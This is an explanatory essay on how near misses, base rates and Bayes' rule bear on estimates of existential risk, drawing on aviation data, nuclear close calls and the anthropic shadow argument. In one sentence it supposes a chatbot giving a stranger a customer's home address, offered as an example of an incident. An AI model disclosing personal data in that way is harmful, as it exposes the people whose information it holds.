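# Near misses, falsifiability and the size of existential risks

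## Near misses, existential risks and how evidence changes an estimate

An existential risk is the chance of an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Writers on the subject mostly discuss nuclear war, pandemics, advanced AI and a few natural hazards such as supervolcanoes. No such event has happened, so nobody can work out its probability by counting past cases. Any estimate has to rely on indirect evidence, and near misses are an obvious source.

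Aviation accidents do occur, and people count them. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, recorded 51 accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025, eight of them fatal. Authorities also collect reports of near misses, and the two counts together give a ratio. *Discussion Paper on Sense and Avoid Safety Level Requirements* (2012), by the British pilots' guild GAPAN, covers 32 million hours of flying in UK airspace from 1999 to 2008. Aircraft collided in mid-air 19 times in that period. Pilots formally reported about ten times as many near misses of the most serious grade, those with an actual risk of collision. The guild also surveyed its members anonymously about such events, and their answers implied a rate 400 times the collision rate. Only 16% of the 680 members replied, from memory, so the larger figure is rough. Still, a hundred serious formal reports from that decade would suggest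 about ten collisions. No such inference is possible for human extinction, because the count of catastrophes is zero.

### Incidents, near misses, false alarms and warning shots

Under the definition of existential risk above, the Second World War was not an existential catastrophe, even though it killed tens of millions of people. A collapse from which the survivors could never recover would be one. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, takes a similar definition from the philosopher Toby Ord and notes that Nick Bostrom's definition covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth, human or not.

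An incident is an event in which a system did something harmful or unauthorised, whether or not it could have become a catastrophe. For example, a chatbot that gives a stranger a customer's home address has caused an incident, but it hasn't brought humanity close to catastrophe. A near miss is an event that did not end in a particular catastrophe but could have done so had a few things gone differently. An event can therefore be a near miss of one catastrophe and not of another. When a military helicopter and a regional jet almost collided beside Reagan National Airport in Washington in 2013, it was a near miss of a mid-air collision but not of anything larger. An asteroid that passes just above the atmosphere is a near miss but not an incident, because no system misbehaved. Some events may be both. A later section discusses whether the 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that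 hosts AI models, was also a near miss of something far worse.

A false alarm is a signal of danger where there is none. False alarms were common at the Washington airport where an Army helicopter and an airliner collided on January 29, 2025, near the site of the 2013 encounter, killing all 67 people aboard. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) presented the analysis of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. In recordings from the half hour before the crash, the tower's conflict alert can be heard behind 18 of the controller's transmissions. Earlier research had estimated that 81–87% of such alerts are a nuisance, for example because the aircraft are already flying apart or the controller has already acted. The alert about 20 seconds before the collision was correct, but it sounded the same as the others. A false alarm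 can also be a near miss of some other catastrophe if people act on it, as happened in several of the Cold War's nuclear close calls.

A warning shot is a near miss or smaller disaster that many people take as evidence of a larger danger, so whether an event counts as one depends partly on how people interpret it. After the near collision of 2013, a group of Washington controllers proposed moving or closing the helicopter route. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, did not adopt the proposal. It removed that part of the route from its charts weeks after the crash of 2025, by which time the conflict between the route and the runway had been visible for at least twelve years.

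### "Near" as a claim about what did not happen

Calling an event a near miss means making a claim about something that didn't happen. The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard* (2016) uses explicit claims of this kind to classify encounters between aircraft. An encounter is "critical" if the aircraft missed each other by chance, "potential" if they would probably have collided had neither pilot acted, and "no hazard" if a collision was improbable whatever the pilots did. Pilots reported 179 encounters for 2015, of which 28 were critical and 95 potential. Radar can measure how far apart two aircraft passed, but not what would have happened if one of the pilots had been looking down at a chart.

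Regulators and engineers have tried to replace the judgement with a distance. A common threshold is 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. According to *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023), it goes back to a 1969 study that relied on pilots' own estimates of distance in about 4,500 near misses. The FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents* has a looser test, which is met by either a possibility of collision at less than 500 feet or a crew member's report that a hazard existed. Under the UK Airprox Board's *Contributory factors and risk ratings*, assessors must consider what happened and disregard what might have happened. But the board's top category is for encounters with a serious risk of collision, and assigning it requires a judgement about what might have happened.

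Depending on the definition, the airspace around Reagan airport had hundreds of near misses a month, about six, or none. Homendy told Congress that helicopters and airplanes near the airport came within one nautical mile and 400 feet of altitude of each other 390 times a month on average. On the two main helicopter routes, they came within 500 feet of each other 5.6 times a month. KBIA (2025), a public radio station, reported the NTSB's totals for October 2021 to December 2024: 15,214 close encounters among 944,179 commercial operations, of which 85 were closer than 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. An automatic FAA system flagged 874 events around the airport over three years, but the agency's reviewers classed none of them as a near mid-air collision. One FAA manager acknowledged that reviewers may differ on whether they see a possible collision. The NTSB has since asked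 the FAA for an objective definition and a public database.

### Credence, base rates and Bayes' rule

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, given what they know. Where records exist, people usually start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen in a set of comparable cases, called the reference class. The choice of reference class can determine the estimate. GAPAN found about one collision per million flying hours for British aviation as a whole, one per 400,000 hours for private and recreational flying, and less than one per 15 million hours for commercial air transport. An airline passenger who started from the overall figure would overestimate the risk of a collision at least fifteenfold.

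The reference class for existential risk is in dispute. An online forum post, *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, takes one from industry, where studies have found between 50 and 3,000 near misses per accident, and applies a ratio of 100 to 1 to global catastrophes. A commenter tried the method on nuclear winter. The risk came to 63% a century assuming one near miss for every year of cold war and one catastrophe per 100 near misses, but 0.21% assuming one near miss a decade and one catastrophe per 3,000. Both sets of inputs looked defensible, yet the results differ by a factor of 300.

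New evidence then moves the credence, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. The rule is simplest in odds. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance for and four against, a probability of 20%. The other ingredient is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

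Suppose that the odds of a real kitchen fire on any one evening are 1 to 3,000, and that the smoke alarm goes off in 90% of fires and on 3% of evenings without one. The likelihood ratio for an alarm is 90/3, or 30, so when it sounds, the odds of a fire rise to 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%. The alarm is strong evidence, but a fire remains unlikely because fires were so rare to begin with. Silence is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 10/97, so a quiet evening lowers the odds to about 1 to 29,000. If the alarm sounds and a neighbour also reports a smell of smoke, one can multiply the odds by a second ratio, but only if the smell and the alarm are independent pieces of evidence. Burnt toast would produce both, so counting both in full would overstate the danger.

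A near miss enters the calculation in the same way as the alarm. Its weight depends on how much more probable it would be if the danger were great than if it were small, not on how frightened anyone was. Reports of near misses can even make the group that collides less often look more dangerous. In GAPAN's figures, British military pilots reported serious near misses at twice the hourly rate of private pilots, yet collided less than half as often. The guild thought the military might have had a lucky decade, but it attributed most of the discrepancy to culture and training, which made military pilots readier to file a report.

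### Three obstacles

This arithmetic is hard to apply to existential risk for three reasons. Nobody would survive to observe the outcome, nobody can observe what would have happened if events had gone differently, and the system changes before enough cases accumulate.

If an outcome has not occurred, the record can only put a ceiling on its risk. British commercial flying had no mid-air collisions in a decade and 14.75 million flying hours, and GAPAN could conclude only that the risk was below 6.7 in 100 million per hour. At that rate, one collision would be expected in the period, but there would still be a 37% chance of none. For 95% confidence, the ceiling has to be three times as high. By the same rule, eighty years without a given catastrophe are consistent with any constant annual risk up to nearly 4%.

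Another advantage of aviation is that the accident registers listed the crashes of pilots who died in collisions and so could not answer the guild's questionnaire. Extinction would leave no register and nobody to read one, so it is doubtful whether a clean record means as much as it does for airlines. People who survived an unrecoverable collapse could look back on it, but too late for the knowledge to help them. After an extinction, nobody could score a forecast that had correctly predicted it, and whether such a forecast is falsifiable in any useful sense is a separate dispute.

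Aviation researchers can at least simulate what would have happened if a near miss had gone differently. They fit models to radar tracks, generate large numbers of encounters and count how many end in a collision. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), a study of air taxis, calculates expected collisions by multiplying the number of near misses by the chance that one becomes a collision if nobody intervenes (about 0.005) and by a factor for the collision-avoidance equipment on board (0.005). A thousand near misses would then produce five collisions without the equipment and 0.025 with it. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a technical review, gives the chance of a collision after a near miss only as "lower than 0.1", so estimates can differ widely even in aviation. But aircraft obey known physics and engineers can rerun an encounter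 as often as they like, whereas nobody has a comparable model of what a duty officer or a president would have decided with slightly worse information.

Some paths to catastrophe may have no single moment that could count as a near miss. Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, which is a single abrupt event, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a shock causes irreversible collapse. Each of these disruptions would be an incident, but perhaps none would be a near miss.

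A changing system makes estimates less reliable even when there are many cases. UK commercial flights had 13 reported near misses of the top grade in GAPAN's ten years, ten of them in the first two years and none in the last three, so the ten-year average is too low for the start of the decade and too high for the end. The ratio of serious events to small ones can also change. Runway incursions in the United States fell by about 1% in 2025 while severe ones rose by 44%, according to AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*. Reporting habits change too. The UK Airprox Board's *Analysis of Airprox in UK Airspace* gives 298 near misses for 2024, 10% more than the year before, and the board suspects that its own outreach to pilots explains part of the rise. The American count of near mid-air collisions fell from 758 in 1985 to 72 in 2009, then rose to 179 by 2015. The Bureau of Transportation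 Statistics warns that these numbers may not be representative because pilots file the reports voluntarily.

This matters less in aviation because new cases arrive every week. Possible near misses of a global catastrophe occur perhaps a few times a decade, and in the meantime governments replace their warning systems and AI developers replace their models. One commenter on the forum post objected on these grounds that statistics from the 1950s no longer mean much. The author replied that old near misses still give a rough idea of how carefully people handle dangerous technology in general. That may be so, but it is a much weaker use of the data than estimating a base rate. An analyst who pools seventy years of cases is mostly describing systems no longer in use, but excluding those systems leaves almost no cases.

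## What a near miss says about risk, tested on nuclear close calls

In January 1961 an American bomber lost a wing and dropped two nuclear bombs near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) report in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* that one landed largely intact, but five of its six failsafe devices failed in the crash. An analyst can treat this as evidence of danger, because five devices failed, or of safety, because the sixth held. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary at the time, saw it as evidence of danger and later reported that a nuclear explosion was averted only because two wires did not cross.

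Both readings can be correct. A near miss is evidence that dangerous events happen, perhaps more often than people had thought, and its harmless ending is evidence that the remaining defences work at least some of the time.

### The rate of near misses and the conversion chance

The two quantities multiply:

annual risk = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

We call the second factor the conversion chance. Strictly, the first factor includes every event of the kind, even any that ended in catastrophe, and the product approximates a probability well only while it is small. A near miss raises the estimate of the first factor, but because it ended harmlessly, it also lowers the estimate of the conversion chance.

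Suppose there have been k near misses and none became a catastrophe. If each had the same conversion chance p, and they were independent, then the probability of k harmless endings in a row was (1 − p)^k. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

The upper bound on the chance that a near miss becomes a disaster is 26% for ten near misses and 4.9% for sixty. The true chance could be higher, but then a record with no disasters would be surprising.

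An analyst who wants a single figure instead of a ceiling needs a prior, a view of p before any evidence. A common choice is the uniform prior, under which every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After k harmless endings, the mean of p is 1/(k + 2), which is 8.3% for ten near misses and 1.6% for sixty. With no near misses, the mean is 50%, which is a very pessimistic starting point for most kinds of accident.

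The table below spreads the near misses over eighty years, roughly the age of nuclear weapons, and multiplies the two factors.

| Near misses in 80 years | Per year | Mean conversion chance | Annual risk at the mean | Upper bound on conversion chance | Annual risk at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 | 8.3% | 1.0% | 26% | 3.2% |
| 60 | 0.75 | 1.6% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| 600 | 7.5 | 0.17% | 1.2% | 0.50% | 3.7% |

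The number of near misses rises sixtyfold from the first row to the last, but the annual risk hardly changes. The extra near misses raise the estimated rate of near misses and lower the estimated chance that one becomes a catastrophe, in almost the same proportion. The annual risk stays close to the ceiling of nearly 4% implied by eighty years without a catastrophe alone, so a bare count of near misses adds almost no information.

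The number of near misses matters a great deal once the analyst has other evidence about the conversion chance. With a fixed ratio, such as the forum post's 100 to 1, ten times as many near misses means ten times the risk. For nuclear war, that evidence usually comes from the details of each case, such as who had to make a decision and what they knew.

A near miss should therefore raise or lower a risk estimate depending on what was uncertain beforehand. Someone who already knew how often radars raise false alarms, but not how officers react to them, should be reassured when an officer ignores one. The same event should worry someone who trusted the officers but believed false alarms were rare. If both quantities were uncertain, the two effects nearly cancel. In the calculation above, an eleventh harmless near miss in the same eighty years would raise the estimated risk by about 1.5%.

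### Cases that differ in severity or share a cause

The formula treats every near miss as an equal and separate test of the defences. Neither assumption holds for nuclear history.

Baum and colleagues compiled 60 historical incidents, one of which, the Second World War, is the only actual nuclear war. The other 59 include the Cuban missile crisis. They also include a study of nuclear options against Iraq that US defense secretary Dick Cheney ordered in 1990, by his own account out of curiosity, and the Islamic State's attempt in 2014 to acquire "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist. Suppose that fifty of sixty such incidents had no chance of leading to war and only ten tested the defences. The upper bound for those ten is 26%, so anyone who applied the pooled bound of 4.9% to the next serious crisis would set it five times too low. Pooling can also hide a single, far more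 dangerous incident. If one of the sixty had an even chance of ending in war and the others had none, there would still be a 50% chance that none would have led to war.

An analyst could sort the cases by severity first, but that requires some agreement about what makes a crisis dangerous. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) notes that scholars tend to assume nuclear crises all follow the same logic but disagree about what it is. Some hold that nuclear weapons discourage escalation at every level. On that view, even a frightening crisis has a low chance of converting into nuclear war.

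The incidents are not independent, because they cluster. At least five of the 60 entries come from the Cuban missile crisis: the crisis itself and four incidents within it between October 25 and 28, 1962. If the caution of the same few leaders kept all five from becoming a war, they are closer to one test than to five. If all 60 incidents are worth only ten independent tests, the bound rises back to 26%.

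Defences can also fail together. In 1968 a bomber carrying nuclear weapons caught fire and crashed near the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The weapons did not explode, but if the base's alarm system had malfunctioned, it could have reported a nuclear explosion at the site that was supposed to detect a Soviet attack. Multiplying the chance of a crash by the average chance of a false report would have understated that danger.

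### The Cuban missile crisis and three false alarms

Documents and testimony from both sides have revealed many points at which the Cuban crisis could have escalated, according to *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System*. Some arose from incomplete information and others from subordinates who acted inappropriately.

The best-known close call of the Cuban missile crisis involved the Soviet submarine B-59. Around October 27, 1962, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force it to the surface near Cuba, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had been out of contact with Moscow for two days and did not know whether war had begun. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the men to ready the torpedo, consulted two other officers and then surfaced. In the popular account, one of those officers, Vasili Arkhipov, vetoed a launch that Savitsky and the other officer wanted. The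 submarine's communications officer later said that Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky and that the crew never came close to launching on purpose, although an accident was possible. Sources also conflict on whether the crew had the authority to fire without orders from Moscow.

The estimate of the conversion chance depends on which account is right. If two of the three officers wanted to fire, a submarine with a different third officer might well have fired. The incident is much weaker evidence that the two countries came close to war if the captain only lost his temper for a few minutes. Even a launch would not have made a full nuclear war certain, because the Americans would still have had to decide how to respond.

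The remaining three cases were false alarms in early-warning systems. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes three levels of conference for assessing warnings at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missiles. If one sensor system suggests an attack, NORAD calls a Missile Display Conference. If a second kind of sensor seems to confirm it, NORAD calls a Threat Assessment Conference. Only a high-confidence warning leads to a Missile Attack Conference, which brings in the president. The yearly figures for 1977 to 1983 total 999 conferences at the first level and six at the second. There is no known American case of the third.

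In 1979 a NORAD technician mistakenly loaded a training tape of a simulated attack into an operational computer. The error was elementary, but the alarm did not reach the third level. A similar mix-up had occurred at a much worse time, on October 28, 1962, when radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile would hit Florida shortly after 9 a.m. They had been running a test tape of an attack when a satellite appeared unexpectedly, and they learned of their mistake when nothing exploded.

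Similar errors can have very different chances of leading to nuclear war. According to an analyst cited by Barrett and colleagues, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and any two of the three were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. During a crisis, intelligence would already point towards an attack, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce that confidence. The political situation can also make a false alarm less credible. In 1960, a new radar system mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile launch, with "99.9 percent certainty", but NORAD dismissed the warning partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

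In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alarm to be false and reported it as false. Barrett and colleagues class this as roughly equal to a Threat Assessment Conference that went no further. In January 1995 the Russian warning system detected a scientific rocket from Norway that resembled a Trident missile launched from a submarine. This warning reached Russia's leaders, who decided not to respond. It is the only case known to Barrett and colleagues in which a US, Soviet or Russian leader explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response to a warning.

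The 1995 alarm passed more levels, so by that measure it was the nearer miss. But the conversion chance also depends on how likely the remaining defences were to hold. Relations between Russia and the West were fairly good in 1995, but in the autumn of 1983 the Soviet leadership feared an American first strike. If Petrov had passed the alarm upwards, his superiors might have been readier to believe it than their successors were twelve years later. Ranking the two cases therefore requires a view of what Petrov's superiors would have done.

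### Models of the risk of nuclear war

Several researchers have split the single conversion chance into a chain of smaller steps, so that they can estimate at least some of the probabilities from history. Regulators of nuclear power plants do something similar, as a later section describes.

Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, presented *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008) as the first risk analysis of deterrence. It covers one path to war, a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis:

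annual risk = initiating events per year × chance of a major crisis × chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon × chance of full-scale war

Hellman counted three possible initiating events in fifty years, or 0.06 a year: the Cuban crisis, President Reagan's threat of a new blockade of Cuba, and NATO's plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. One of the three became a major crisis, so the second factor is 0.33. There is no historical data for the last two factors, so Hellman used a range of 0.1 to 0.5 for each. Multiplying the four factors gives a risk of between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, calls this a lower bound because it leaves out every other cause of war.

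Baum and colleagues object that three events are a tiny sample and that Hellman should have given ranges for the first two factors as well. They point out that with slightly different luck, there might have been one initiating event or five. But the number of initiating events matters less than that suggests, because the product of the two factors depends on the number of crises, and there was just one. If only Cuba had counted, the rate would have been 0.02 and the chance of a crisis 1, and the product would still have been one major crisis in fifty years. There is no data for the other two factors in the estimate.

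Hellman has also put the risk from all sources at about 1% a year, which would mean a 63% chance of at least one nuclear war over a century. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman 2022) compares the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chambered gun, the risk would have risen from 1.1% to 17% a year. Even at 17% a year, there was a 58% chance that the first three years of the war would pass without a nuclear attack, as they did, so those years are only weak evidence against this very high figure.

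Barrett and colleagues modelled a different path, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm or a nuclear terrorist attack for a strike by the other side and launches what it believes is a counter-attack. They used the false-alarm figures for 1977 to 1983, an annual chance of a crisis between 0 and 6%, and estimates of how many minutes leaders would have to decide. They ran the calculation 10,000 times with inputs drawn from these ranges.

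The base case assumes that leaders might believe a false alarm even in calm times. It gives a median risk of 0.9% a year and a mean of 2%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3% and the interval runs from 0.001% to 5%. The upper end is 350 times the lower end in the first interval and 5,000 times in the second.

Part of this spread comes from using the uniform prior for events that have never happened. Barrett and colleagues used it to estimate the chance that leaders would launch in response to a serious false alarm. A single harmless case, such as 1995, then gives a mean of one in three, which few people would defend as a best guess. They acknowledge that the method is better suited to giving a range, and that its weakness is most obvious at this step. Their results also show the cancelling effect in the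 table. When they assumed fewer false alarms, the modelled risk fell by less than the number of alarms did, because the procedure had been tested fewer times and the estimated chance that an alarm would reach the leaders went up.

Barrett and colleagues also checked their results against the historical record. Their model covers systems in place since about 1975, and 37 years had passed without an inadvertent war. Applying the same formula to years instead of near misses gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/37), or 8% a year. The model's mean of 2% is well below this bound, but so is almost every figure anyone has proposed. Barrett and colleagues concede that many readers will find 8% too high for the test to be useful.

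The base-case median is close to Hellman's 1%. The agreement only weakly supports either figure, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis probabilities from Hellman's work, and his 1% covers all causes of war while their figure covers only mistaken launches. Their model may be more useful for comparing policies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm, and the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. Such a comparison can be valid even if all the absolute figures are too high.

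Baum and colleagues took the broadest approach, dividing the ways a nuclear war could begin into 14 scenarios. In six, a country strikes first on purpose because of a war or crisis. In the other eight, it wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has already taken place. They found incidents for 12 of the scenarios, but no case of a proxy war that threatened to escalate inadvertently or of a bomb that nearly exploded by accident on foreign soil. They declined to estimate a probability because they would have had to judge how close each incident came to war, which experts disagree about, and they wrote that any figure would have involved "considerable guesswork".

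All these models estimate the risk of nuclear war. Estimating existential risk also requires the chance that such a war would be an existential catastrophe, and near misses provide no evidence about that.

### Luck or safeguards

The disagreement about closeness is partly about luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued since the 1990s that accidents, false alarms and unintended escalation make nuclear war a serious possibility. He was responding to Kenneth Waltz, who believed that deterrence reduced the probability almost to zero. Benoît Pelopidas, also a political scientist, argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) that people are overconfident about how well they can control nuclear crises. A 2014 report he co-wrote for Chatham House, a British policy institute, concludes that the world "has, indeed, been lucky". It gives much of the credit to individuals, who often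 disobeyed protocol.

Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, reviewed 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and came to the opposite conclusion, that the people in charge of nuclear weapons were prudent, with rare exceptions. Tertrais also judged that none of the incidents was a very close call and that some were far from it. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, also doubts that the danger was frequent and suggests that the Cuban crisis may have been the last real threat of thermonuclear war.

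The longer the list of close calls, the harder it is to argue that luck prevented nuclear war each time. If each close call had a one in ten chance of ending in nuclear war, the probability of avoiding war was 35% for ten close calls, 4% for thirty and 0.2% for sixty. The record is compatible with a few grave close calls or many mild ones, but hardly with many grave ones, unless it is biased because only survivors can observe it. The next section discusses that possibility.

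Counting does not prove the optimists right either. Even if all 49 of Tertrais's cases were comparable and independent, they would only put the conversion chance below about 6%. To conclude that most were distant, we have to examine the history of each case. Gavin's position also implies more risk than it may seem to. If Cuba was the only serious case in eighty years, the uniform prior gives it a conversion chance of one in three, and the annual risk is about 0.4%, near the top of Hellman's range for a crisis of this kind.

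The two camps agree on many of the facts, and both can say that Petrov made a sound decision, but they differ on whether to count such a decision as part of the system. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* argues that it should count, because wars result from decisions rather than accidents, so a country can prevent an accidental war by constraining decisions as well as by preventing accidents. If most officers in Petrov's position would have done the same, their caution is as real a safeguard as a locked switch. If he was unusual, the Soviet Union was lucky that he was on duty that night. Settling this would take evidence about other officers, which is why the rival accounts of B-59 matter so much. In one of them, two out of three men were ready to fire.

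On the available evidence, Tertrais is probably right about most of the incidents, since many never got past the first defence. That does not refute Pelopidas, because the risk may be concentrated in two or three cases, and the chance that those would have ended in disaster can only be estimated within a wide range.

### Secrecy and disputed accounts

Governments have good reasons to hide their near misses, so the public record is incomplete. NORAD has not released false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, and the figures Barrett and colleagues used were already three decades old. More recent errors in other parts of the American nuclear force have become public. In 2007 a bomber flew with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that its crew did not know were aboard, and in 2010 controllers lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for 45 minutes. Baum and colleagues expect their list to over-represent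 the United States, which is relatively open about its history.

Andrew Bennett, a political scientist who recommends case studies of close calls, argues that a fuller list would help to set a lower bound on nuclear risks, since the true number of cases is presumably higher than the known one. His argument holds for the number of close calls but not for the probability of war. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* includes a guess that the public knows of only one nuclear near miss in ten. If so, there were perhaps 600 rather than 60, but because the hidden ones also ended harmlessly, the estimated risk would barely change, as the table shows. Secrecy would distort the estimate more if officials hide the worst cases most carefully, because the known cases would then be milder than the hidden ones and an estimate based on their details would be too low.

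Some publicly reported close calls may never have happened. John Bordne, who served with an American missile unit on Okinawa, reported decades later that on October 28, 1962, his base received an order to launch 32 nuclear missiles. He said the crews became suspicious because a launch order would normally come with the highest alert level, DEFCON 1, and this one did not. When they asked whether to raise the level, their superiors quickly withdrew the order, which they had sent by mistake. Others dispute this account, and Baum and colleagues accept that there may have been no launch order.

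If Bordne's account is true, it is among the most serious near misses on record, because an apparent order to fire had reached the people who could carry it out. An analyst who thinks the account is 30% likely to be true can count it as three-tenths of a near miss. But the analyst should not add it in full to the rate of near misses and then use its harmless ending as evidence that the crews were reliable, since both the order and the ending depend on the same testimony.

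Other accounts have looked less alarming after further research. President Truman claimed in 1952 that he had forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946 with an ultimatum that included a nuclear threat, but researchers have found no evidence of such an ultimatum. Reports that a Soviet submarine carried nuclear weapons into the Bay of Bengal during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan seem to come from a misunderstanding of the term "nuclear submarine". An early report said that Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, authorised the assembly of 13 nuclear weapons during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, but an eyewitness later said that she had rejected even a proposal to demonstrate one. Secrecy can therefore keep real near misses off a list while rumour adds false ones, and these errors need not cancel out.

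### How people react to near misses

A rational observer of a harmless near miss would adjust both factors. Experiments suggest that people often take in only the reassuring half.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space project whose mission ended in success, in failure, or in a near miss that escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much higher than after a failure. In their summary for *Management Insights* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley add that participants also thought the near-miss manager more deserving of promotion than one whose same decisions had led to failure. They connect the result with the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. Foam debris had regularly struck earlier shuttles during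 ascent, and each safe return seems to have made NASA's engineers and managers less worried about it.

In a second set of studies, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. Those who knew of an earlier near miss chose the riskier one more often. They felt safer but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from associations in memory and the estimate from deliberate calculation, so one can change without the other.

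The same pattern appeared with natural disasters. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that people who knew of an earlier near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance. In a second experiment, which varied the stated probability of damage, a near miss still strongly affected whether participants said they would evacuate before a hurricane. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports that specialists in risk and natural disasters bought less insurance after a near miss, just as members of the public did.

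Feeling safer after a near miss is not always a mistake, since a harmless ending can be evidence that the defences work. In the hurricane experiment, however, participants were given the probability of damage, and a lucky escape in an earlier storm was no reason to disregard it. Nuclear planners have no such figure, so some reassurance is reasonable for them, but they would be wrong to forget that the event is also evidence of how often things go wrong.

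How a near miss is presented can reverse its effect. In *Close encounters*, Dillon distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people see as disasters avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, which they see as disasters that almost happened. A person whose house escaped a mudslide may conclude that it stands in a safe place, or may think of the tree that happened to stop the mud. People who see a near miss the second way are more likely to take precautions. In an experiment described in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), participants who learned of an earlier hurricane that had done no damage took fewer precautions than those who knew of no earlier storm or had heard about visible harm. The harmless near miss had made them more optimistic in general but had not changed their appetite for risk.

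Evidence from outside these experiments is mixed. Dillon cites Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's study of whether two hurricanes in 1996 produced a "cry wolf" effect. The first, Bertha, missed South Carolina after people had evacuated, but the miss played only a minor role in their decisions when the second, Fran, approached. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* reports that some studies of farmers found that a near miss made them more cautious, while others found that it made them feel more in control. Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, found that near-losses changed how much insurance people bought and sold when the outcome depended on what others would do, but not how individuals valued insurance on their own. The effect seems real but depends on the setting and on what people remember.

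The loss of firsthand memory is a particular problem with nuclear war. Pelopidas notes that the last senior decision-maker from the Cuban missile crisis has died. Officials who took part could describe it as a disaster that almost happened, but their successors know it mainly as a crisis that ended well.

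## Does our own survival hide past danger?

The absence of a nuclear war suggests that few of the close calls were grave, but only survivors can examine that record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that survivors will systematically underestimate how often lethal events happen. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that would have left no one to observe them.

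The worry is a version of survivorship bias, the mistake of treating those who survived something as typical of everyone who faced it. Suppose an investigator seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. None has had a fatal heart attack, but that is no evidence for the diet, because the investigator would have found some centenarians even if the diet were bad for the heart.

Geologists estimate the frequency of asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions from craters and ash. If an asteroid 100 km across had hit the Earth in the last million years, nobody would be here to find the crater. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the lack of such craters does not show that these impacts are rare. They expect this bias to affect frequency estimates for any hazard that could have wiped out our ancestors and whose frequency is uncertain and known mainly from traces on Earth. These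 hazards include asteroids, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares. The bias has little effect on estimates for black hole collisions, because astronomers can estimate the chance of one by surveying the Sun's neighbourhood.

The argument has been applied to the safety of particle colliders. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without disaster. One feared disaster is vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. Ćirković and colleagues reply that no observer could ever find vacuum decay in their own past, so the Earth's survival does not show that the risk is low. Tegmark and Bostrom had made the same point about cosmic disasters in general in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*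 (2005). They argued that, despite nearly four billion years of life on Earth, a typical region of space could be sterilised every 10,000 years and the Earth could have been extremely lucky.

### Where the factor of 5.5 comes from

Ćirković and colleagues support their claim with a simple model. In each period of history, a supervolcano erupts with probability P, and life survives an eruption with probability Q. Each period then has three possible outcomes:

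- no eruption, with probability 1 − P
- an eruption that life survives, with probability PQ
- an eruption that ends life, with probability P(1 − Q)

Survivors can have only the first two outcomes in their past. Among those, the share of periods with an eruption is:

expected frequency in survivors' records = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

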